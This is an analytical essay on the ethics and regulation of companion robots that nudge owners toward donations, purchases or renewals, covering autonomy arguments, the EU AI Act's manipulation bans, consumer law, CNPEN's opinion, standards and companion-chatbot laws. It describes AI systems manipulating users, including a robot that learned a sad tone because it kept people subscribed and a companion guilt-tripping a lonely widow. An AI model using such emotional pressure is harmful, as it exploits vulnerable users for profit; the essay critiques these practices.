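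Empathy can also mislead people. Borenstein and Arkin cite the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who argues that empathy leads to bias and preferential treatment, and the psychologist Paul Bloom, who denies that more empathy always makes people behave better. We feel it most easily for people who are close to us or resemble us. For example, the robot recommends the heart charity because of the owner's own family, whereas Rawls's concern for the worst off might favour strangers with malaria. A robot that builds on empathy could strengthen adults' preference for their own group, the same preference that the playroom robot was supposed to weaken in children.

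Borenstein and Arkin don't try to settle this dispute. A designer could have the robot draw attention to people whom its owner tends to overlook, but the designer would then be using a principle of fairness to decide who deserves attention, and empathy would only supply the motivation. The robot would also need to stop encouraging generosity at some point. Borenstein and Arkin warn that some users might give so much that they couldn't pay their bills or save for their children's education.

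### Why "it's for your own good" doesn't apply

People usually defend nudges by saying that they benefit the person being nudged. Borenstein and Arkin distinguish weak paternalism, which steers people towards what they would have chosen with more information or a clearer mind, from strong paternalism, which overrides a voluntary choice, as a law requiring motorcycle helmets does. Neither can justify a robot that asks its owner to give to famine relief, because the owner ends up poorer and somebody else benefits. Ivanković and Kudlek (2025) point out that some of the earliest and best-known nudges, such as organ donation defaults, are also meant to benefit other people, although philosophers have only recently begun to ask how such nudges fit with moral thinking.

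One could argue that generosity also benefits the owner by improving the owner's character. Borenstein and Arkin discuss this idea as "moral paternalism" and expect some people to find it repugnant because they would see it as tampering with who they are. It also passes the test that Thaler and Sunstein set for their own paternalism only if the owners themselves would agree that they are better off.

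A better defence is that people have duties to others. The law requires drivers to stop at red lights to protect other people, and this requirement is justified even if stopping doesn't benefit the driver. So a nudge that serves others isn't necessarily harder to justify than a paternalistic one. But most people think nobody should be forced to give to charity.

In *Nudging for Liberals*, Moles (2015) argues that while others live in severe poverty, we have no right to keep all our after-tax income, so giving could be a duty. But we do have a right not to have the money taken from us and donated. A nudge can get people to do their duty without violating that right.

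### The argument for permitting it

Moles is writing about governments. Applied to companion robots, the argument would go roughly like this:

1. People owe help to others and often fail to give it.
2. A robot can nudge them to give it while leaving them free to refuse.
3. The help is worth having even if a nudge prompted it.
4. The nudges don't make people worse at judging for themselves what they owe.
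5. If all of this is true, the nudges are permissible.
6. So robots may nudge people to help others.

Not everyone accepts that people owe help to others. Robert Nozick, one of the critics of Rawls whom Borenstein and Arkin mention, held that people are entitled to whatever they have acquired fairly, so a follower of his could admire charity without regarding it as a duty. Even people who accept the duty disagree about which causes deserve their money. Arkin, who also worked on the IEEE's standard for ethical nudging, compared the robot to the angel on a person's shoulder, without the devil, in an interview with Brown, *"Robotic Nudging" Might Make Us Happier and Less Embarrassed*. But he acknowledged that the result depends on whose morality the robot has, and imagined one working for the Islamic State that encouraged its owner to behead someone.

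A more realistic worry is a robot that raises money for one side of the abortion debate. The premise is safest for causes like famine relief, which nearly every moral theory supports. An opt-in robot could avoid most of the disagreement by letting owners choose their own causes, but it would then help them act on their existing values and could do little about unjust ones.

The designer's power is a problem for the claim that owners are free to refuse. Moles requires nudges to be easy to resist, and adopts Saghai's view that this depends partly on the person's situation. Borenstein and Arkin suggest that the robot wait for a "vulnerable moment", when its owner will find it hardest to say no, which undermines this defence of their proposal. They also ask who has the moral authority to choose the causes, and warn that hackers could redirect the robots or that companies could use the profiles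 to sell things. If a million robots each raised £20 a year, whoever chose the charity would control £20 million. Letting owners choose the charity and when the robot asks would reduce this power, but the company would still decide how it asks.

Another objection is that people deserve less credit for a gift if a robot prompted it. Observers do seem to give nudged donors less credit. In three studies of 606 university students in total, *Nudging* (Wu and Jin, 2020) found that such donors seemed less intrinsically motivated to help others. But this finding is about donors' reputations, and observers can be wrong about motives. Someone who cares about refugees but keeps forgetting to donate still acts out of concern for them after a reminder, unlike someone who donates to make the robot stop looking sad. Either gift buys the refugees the same amount of food, though, so the help is worth having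 in both cases. The objection is more damaging to the hope of making people more just, because a person who gives only to please a robot hasn't become more just.

The remaining worry is that people who rely on prompts will stop noticing for themselves when somebody needs help. In an online experiment, *Altruism begets altruism* found that nudging people to donate could also increase their later donations. But Hackenburg and colleagues tested charity conversations with an AI and detected no effect on a new donation months later. Neither result shows what happens to people's judgement, because someone can give regularly without thinking about whom to help or why. A better test would be whether people who had lived with such a robot noticed a kind of need that it had never mentioned.

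Klincewicz proposes robots that train people's moral abilities directly. The robot would ask people about their choices and values, using ancient Stoic exercises such as reviewing one's day. The aim is to make them better at seeing other people's perspectives. This seems less likely to weaken people's judgement than telling them where to send money. It isn't neutral, though, because Stoicism is a view about how to live. A selfish person could also review each day calmly and remain selfish.

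The remaining claim, that such nudges are permissible if the other premises hold, is plausible for an open suggestion that people can easily refuse. Moles goes further and argues that a person's duty can justify deceiving them. If a child is drowning in a shallow pond and Joe won't jump in because he fears the water is cold, it is permissible to tell him falsely that it is warm. But this is an emergency in which only Joe can help. There are always hungry people, so if their need justified deception in the same way, charities and their robots would be allowed to lie all the time.

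Moles also defends showing people pictures of starving children, arguing that the pictures help them respond appropriately to a real problem. This defence doesn't apply to the robot's sad eyes, because they make the owner feel sorry for a robot that isn't really in need.

### Why liberals can disagree

Rodogno argues in *Who Is Afraid of Robotic Nudges?* that liberalism, the tradition Rawls belonged to, gives no single answer to whether robots may nudge people, because the answer depends on how liberals understand autonomy and how they value it politically. According to *Nudging and Autonomy* (2020), people who claim that nudges violate autonomy seldom explain in detail what they mean by the term.

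In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch distinguishes two senses of autonomy: sovereignty, which is having the final say over one's own life, and non-alienation, which is living in accordance with one's deepest commitments. He imagines being on a diet for good reasons and giving in to a dessert. If his son takes the dessert away, Enoch's life fits his commitments better, but he has lost the final say.

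A liberal who cares about sovereignty can accept a robot that suggests donations if its owner can refuse and can turn the suggestions off. One who cares about non-alienation will first ask what the owner is committed to. The robot helps an owner who wants to fight poverty but keeps putting it off. If the owner is devoted to something else, the same suggestion may lead them away from it, even if it is easy to refuse.

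Enoch thinks that full autonomy also requires a connection between having the final say and getting an outcome that fits one's values, and that nudging breaks this connection. One of his examples is a person who waits until after a good dinner to discuss holiday plans, because their partner is then more likely to agree. The partner has the final say and may well enjoy the holiday, but the connection between the two is missing. A robot that waits until someone is in the right mood to ask for a donation does the same thing. But Enoch is mainly concerned with paternalistic nudges, and notes that other considerations may matter more when a nudge benefits someone else.

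Liberals also differ in how they value autonomy. Some treat it as a limit on what others may do to us, and the benefit to a hungry stranger can't justify crossing that limit. Others treat it as one good among several, so a small loss of autonomy for the owner might be justified by a large benefit to the stranger, who also needs food to live an autonomous life. Some liberals see little loss to weigh. *Nudging Within Political Liberalism* argues that nudges infringe autonomy no more than everyday influences do, and that people can use their reason to override them.

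### A child's pocket money

Suppose nine-year-old Maya gets £5 a week. Her parents have set the household robot to ask her every Saturday, "Would you like to give £1 to the food bank?" They haven't asked Maya whether she wants this, and she doesn't know they arranged it. If she says no, she keeps all the money.

Moles's argument from duty is weak here, because a child with £5 a week probably doesn't owe the food bank anything. Her parents could give it £52 a year themselves, so the food bank's need can't justify steering Maya either. A better reason is that her parents want to raise her to think of others, which makes the nudge partly for her own good. Borenstein and Arkin report widespread agreement that nudging children is generally permissible, and note that parents may offer a child rewards for good behaviour when a stranger may not. The parents' consent therefore matters, because it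 means the robot is acting for them and not just for its manufacturer, though it doesn't make the gift Maya's own choice.

Parents have the final say over much of a nine-year-old's life, but the point of pocket money is to let the child decide something. A defender of sovereignty could therefore accept the question as long as Maya can refuse without consequences, which rules out having the robot report her refusals to her parents. An opt-out version that took £1 unless she objected would be worse, because a child who wasn't paying attention could lose a fifth of her money. If she couldn't refuse at all, her parents would in effect be cutting her pocket money to £4, which they are entitled to do, but they shouldn't tell her she is being generous.

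On the non-alienation view, whether the robot's question respects Maya's autonomy depends on what she cares about. If she worries about classmates who come to school hungry, the question helps her act on her concern. If she is saving for a £60 bicycle, giving £1 a week means waiting 15 weeks instead of 12, and she may regret having said yes. But a nine-year-old's commitments are still forming, and the robot may shape them. If Maya grows up to value charity because the robot praised her for it every Saturday, her later approval is weak evidence that the robot respected her autonomy.

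Enoch's view focuses on how Maya reaches her decision. If the robot smiles when she says yes and looks sad when she says no, she may give her pound to cheer it up, even if she also cares about hungry people. Her choice would then match her concern only by luck. She would be more likely to decide for the right reason if the robot explained what the food bank does and reacted the same way to either answer.

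Maya's parents could meet most of these objections by telling her about the arrangement and letting her choose the cause. They would still have to decide whether to let her turn the question off permanently. Respect for her control over her money is a reason to let her, but parents who see the question as part of her education may want to keep asking it, much as they keep reminding her to say thank you.

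## Laws and standards on manipulation by machines

Maya's parents can have the robot ask for her pound every Saturday without breaking the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, because the Act's duties for users don't apply to people using a system privately at home. This exemption doesn't cover the company that sells the robot. Article 5 of the Act bans two kinds of manipulation, among other uses of AI, and a company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the two manipulation bans apply only where significant harm has occurred or is reasonably likely, and most of the nudges that researchers have tested are far from causing harm that serious.

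### What Article 5 bans

Article 5(1)(a) applies to an AI system that somebody sells or uses if all of the following are true:

- **Technique:** the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- **Distortion:** these are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
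- **Significant harm:** the decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban in Article 5(1)(b) also requires distortion and significant harm, but it applies to systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, whatever technique they use.

The Act doesn't define most of these terms. The main aid to interpreting them is the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025). According to the Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

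The guidelines interpret "technique" broadly. Manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances that make people easier to influence, as many nudges do. The examples of "subliminal" techniques include misdirection, which means drawing attention to one thing so that people don't notice another. A voicebot that describes the strawberry mousse at length but mentions the price only briefly might qualify. The ban also covers cases where people know they are being influenced but can't resist, so it can apply to open guilt trips, which some philosophers don't count as manipulation.

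The manipulation also doesn't have to be intentional. The guidelines mention systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or because the techniques earn a reward, as the exercise robot did when it learned to sound sad. They make an exception for behaviour that is "merely incidental", if the company has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The exercise robot's software kept the sad tone because it made people stay, so the tone wouldn't qualify as incidental.

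Distortion is harder to establish. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a think tank analysis, explains that the influence must be substantial and go beyond lawful persuasion. A regulator would also have to show that people made a decision they would not otherwise have made. An experiment with a control group can show this for a group of customers, but seldom for an individual customer.

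Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, whether it is significant depends on its severity, scale, intensity, duration, reversibility, context and cumulative effects, and on how vulnerable the affected people are. The Commission wants the bans interpreted narrowly because they carry the highest fines in the Act.

The guidelines expressly permit studies of how people respond to subliminal or deceptive AI if the system exists only for research. A company that tests sales lines on customers in their homes can't rely on this exemption.

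### Three spoken nudges

Suppose that robots say the following to their owners:

- **A default upgrade:** "I'll send your coffee by express delivery for €9 more, unless you'd rather wait."
- **A guilt appeal:** "I'll be all alone if you send me back." The owner is an 82-year-old widow who rarely sees anyone and wants to cancel a companion robot that costs €40 a month.
- **A push towards charity:** "The food bank is short this week. Would you like to give €5?"

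| | Default upgrade | Guilt appeal | Charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Arguably, since it exploits the pull of defaults | Yes, if it plays on false sympathy | No, if the food bank really is short |
| Exploited vulnerability | None | Perhaps age, but not loneliness alone | None |
| Material distortion | Doubtful, since the robot states the price | Likely, if she would otherwise have cancelled | No |
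| Significant harm | No | Not from one month's fee, but possible over time | No |
| Banned by Article 5 | No | Only in serious cases | No |

The delivery charge would fall outside the ban even if the robot didn't mention the price, because losing €9 isn't significant harm. Yet a company would profit from a default through many such small losses. If it uses the line on a million owners and a quarter of them pay for speed they didn't want, it collects €2.25 million. Scale is one factor in judging harm, but the Future of Privacy Forum adds that the effects on individuals must be material and significant in each case, so many small losses probably don't amount to a banned practice.

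The widow's case is the most borderline. If the appeal works because of age-related cognitive decline, the relevant ban is Article 5(1)(b). If it would work equally well on a lonely 40-year-old, the relevant ban is Article 5(1)(a), because loneliness isn't on the list of vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b). One more month costs her €40, which is unlikely to count as significant harm under either provision. If the robot repeats the appeal whenever she tries to cancel and she keeps paying for three years, the total is €1,440, which could be significant for someone on a small pension. The argument for a ban would be even stronger if the robot persuaded her to spend her savings or stop seeing her family.

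Official examples involve this more serious kind of harm. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, mentions systems that cheat older people out of their money through scams and misleading offers. In an example from the Commission's guidelines, a therapeutic chatbot exploits people with cognitive disabilities to sell them expensive medical products.

The ban may be even weaker against emotional harm. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report by a Sciences Po law clinic and the European consumer organisation BEUC, tested three AI companions, including Replika. It concludes that the requirement of significant harm often excludes psychological harm. The guidelines do recognise psychological harm, so the difficulty is probably proving it. The widow could show what she paid with a bank statement, but it would be hard for her to document that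 she felt too guilty to leave.

The appeal for the food bank is lawful persuasion if it is true, and an emotional version could be too. But Article 5 makes no exception for good causes. If a robot invented a famine and its owner gave away the rent money, all the elements of the ban could be present. They could also be present if a robot used manipulation to bring about what Borenstein and Arkin worried about, users giving so much that they can't pay their bills. Maya's pound a week is too little to matter, although the vulnerability ban protects everyone under 18, as the 5Rights Foundation points out in *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children are now illegal*.

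### The position in December 2026

The bans on manipulation have applied since February 2025. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It added bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It did not lower the threshold of significant harm for manipulation.

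National authorities have been able to enforce Article 5 since August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum describes their supervision as highly fragmented. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain. The right to complain helps only if people suspect something, and most of Sabour's participants did not.

The Act also has transparency rules, which don't depend on harm. Companies must design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with a machine. The amendments did not delay these obligations, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Another rule requires AI-generated audio to carry a machine-readable mark. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), it has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. These rules can expose a cloned voice on the telephone,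 but they do little about robot nudging. The widow already knows that her companion is a robot, and she can't learn from an inaudible mark who profits when she keeps the robot.

### Where consumer law reaches further

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 also prohibits practices that materially distort people's decisions, but doesn't require significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that a practice need only be likely to influence an average consumer's decision about a transaction, and nobody has to prove that it did. A misleading €9 upgrade could therefore be unlawful under this directive while remaining outside Article 5. However, the average consumer is a poor standard for judging a robot that tailors its wording to one owner.

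The directive also blacklists certain practices as always unfair, including telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in danger if they don't buy. A robot that says it will be scrapped unless its owner renews comes close to this, though a court would have to decide whether a claim about a machine's fate counts.

Under the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, customers can reclaim an extra charge that a trader added by default, because silence isn't express consent. This seems to cover a robot that adds paid express delivery unless the customer objects. It is less clear whether it covers a robot that orders a more expensive coffee than usual, since the coffee is the main purchase and not an extra.

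Consumer law offers less protection against the charity appeal, because it mainly covers buying and selling. Data protection law matters when the robot asks for information instead of money. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that Europe's data protection board regards nudging as unfair if it subconsciously manipulates people into decisions that weaken the protection of their data. "I could help you more if you let me keep our conversations" might be such a nudge.

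National law can add protection. CNPEN notes that in France, a contract is void if one party obtained the other's consent by fraud, which includes deliberately concealing decisive information. Abusing a person's weakness is a crime there, which could matter in a case like the widow's.

The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative and addictive design. It held a public consultation in 2025 and planned to publish a proposal in late 2026. The act is not in force as of December 2026, since the European Parliament and the member states would have to agree on the text after the proposal is published.

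### The French opinion

CNPEN adopted its opinion on conversational agents in September 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal. Its recommendations aren't binding, but they address nudging more directly than the Act does, and they apply even to nudges that do little harm.

If a machine's intended use includes influencing users, CNPEN recommends that the manufacturer tell them so and obtain their consent, which they can withdraw at any time. The manufacturer should also explain the nature and origin of the machine's messages. Under this recommendation, a company could sell the opt-in version of Borenstein and Arkin's charitable robot, but not the version that nudges people from the start or the one whose nudges they can't switch off.

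The words "intended use" leave a gap. The exercise robot's manufacturer could claim that it had nothing to disclose, because nobody intended the robot to make its owners feel guilty. The AI Act covers such unintended effects only if they are seriously harmful. Two of CNPEN's other proposals would partly close the gap. Companies should tell users that a machine adapts to them and profiles them, and users should be able to report unwanted expressions so that the developer changes the machine.

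CNPEN foresaw how a machine could learn to use the sad goodbye. Developers often measure a conversation's success by how long users stay, and a machine that learns from this measure may adopt unacceptable strategies. CNPEN gives the example of a chatbot that insults people because they tend to answer back.

For simulated emotion, CNPEN recommends proportionality, meaning that developers should use emotion detection and artificial empathy only as far as a machine's purpose requires. They should also explain the limits of the simulation. CNPEN observes that a "sad" chatbot might worsen one person's depression but relieve another's pain, so it doesn't propose a general ban. By the standard of proportionality, the exercise robot may need to detect frustration during a difficult stretch, but it doesn't need to sound sad when someone cancels. CNPEN admits that explanation has only a limited effect,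 because some users become emotionally involved even when they know they are talking to a machine.

CNPEN recommends that public authorities assess how talking toys might influence children's behaviour and regulate them accordingly, rather than relying on parents' consent. It also recommends designing machines that give medical advice so that patients don't trust them too much or mistake them for doctors.

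### An unfinished standard for nudging

Technical standards are usually voluntary, but they can turn a principle such as proportionality into something an engineer can check. The IEEE approved its project on nudging, P7008, in June 2017. The authorisation, *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* (2017), names as chair Laurence Devillers, whose team later ran the Paris-Saclay experiments. The group expected its first ballot in December 2018.

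In August 2026, more than nine years after that approval, the project's page still described P7008 as a draft. P7008 is also not among the standards that IEEE's standards association approved in June 2026 (IEEE SA, 2026). No company can therefore claim to comply with a published version of it.

IEEE's *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* covers systems that adapt in order to influence behaviour "by subtle means". It sets out processes for designing, monitoring and evaluating these systems, and would require organisations to produce specific documents as evidence that they had taken adequate steps to prevent harm. These documents would help inspectors, who often can't tell from a robot's words why the company chose them.

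The project has changed its approach since an earlier IEEE description, which defined nudges as "overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations" designed to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. This is much broader than Thaler and Sunstein's definition because it doesn't require that people remain free to choose. But it is also narrower, since a nudge has to be designed to influence someone, so the sad tone that nobody designed might not have counted. The draft's emphasis on systems that adapt fits that case better.

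Other standards may overtake it. ISO's draft *Artificial intelligence — AI-enhanced nudging* gives organisations definitions, guidelines and examples. DIN, Germany's standards body, invited public comments on the draft from July to September 2026 (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The draft is also a candidate for adoption as a European standard.

The IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy*, published in June 2026, concerns general-purpose AI that acts as a person's partner. In the same month, the IEEE began a project on safety and trust in people's relationships with robots at home, in schools and around children. A robot that befriends its owner and then sells them something could fall under several of these documents.

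### Companion chatbots in California, New York and China

Some governments have made rules specifically for machines that people treat as companions. California began with a law, in force since July 2019, that according to CNPEN requires conversational agents to reveal that they are machines if they sell products or try to sway voters.

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers AI systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a person's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The definition doesn't require a screen, so it could include companion robots. The law exempts stand-alone voice assistants, but only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. A smart speaker that expresses sadness when its owner leaves may therefore not be exempt.

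Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. But the law as passed doesn't forbid a companion from making an adult feel guilty about leaving.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for users at risk of suicide or self-harm. Companions must tell users that they aren't human at the start of a conversation and every three hours in a long one. The notice may be spoken, which suits a robot. Again, the law defines a companion by whether it simulates a relationship rather than by the type of device, and has no general ban on emotional pressure.

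China's internet regulator went further in draft rules on humanlike AI published in December 2025. The draft would forbid providers from using "emotional traps" to induce people to make unreasonable decisions, and from obstructing users who want to leave an emotional companion. It covers humanlike interaction through sound as well as text. Of all these texts, it deals most directly with the sad goodbye, and it wouldn't require proof that the robot had caused significant harm. Its effect would depend largely on which decisions officials considered unreasonable.

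### What a developer can check

A developer can test a spoken nudge before release without waiting for a court or a standards committee. For the exercise robot's yearly renewal, the developer can start by writing down what the owner and the company each gain from a month and from a year. The developer can then randomly assign half of a group of new owners to a monthly default and half to a yearly one. A month later, the robot asks everyone which plan they would choose, with nothing preselected. If most people who got the yearly plan now prefer the monthly one, the default serves the company.

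Refusing should take no more effort than accepting. If a user can renew a plan by saying "yes", saying "no" should be enough to decline, without a second appeal, a sad tone or a phone call to customer service. The robot also has to recognize the refusal. In the study by Vonschallen and colleagues, Pepper's mishearings often went unnoticed. Developers should therefore test refusals with older voices, strong accents and a television on in the background. The robot shouldn't charge anything when an answer is unclear.

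Before the owner answers, the robot should state how long the plan lasts, how much more it costs than the alternative, and whether the company earns more from it. If the robot adapts its offers to the owner, it should say so and give the same facts every time.

The company should record what the robot offered, the words and tone it used, how the owner answered and whether the owner later cancelled. It should also record which alternatives it tested and what result the software was designed to improve. CNPEN wants dialogue strategies to be available for audits and legal proceedings, but acknowledges that storing conversations conflicts with data protection. An inspector who is checking renewals doesn't need a year of conversations recorded in someone's home. The log should be detailed enough to show whether the robot sounds saddest with the owners who find it hardest to cancel, but the sales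 team shouldn't be able to use the log to identify those owners.
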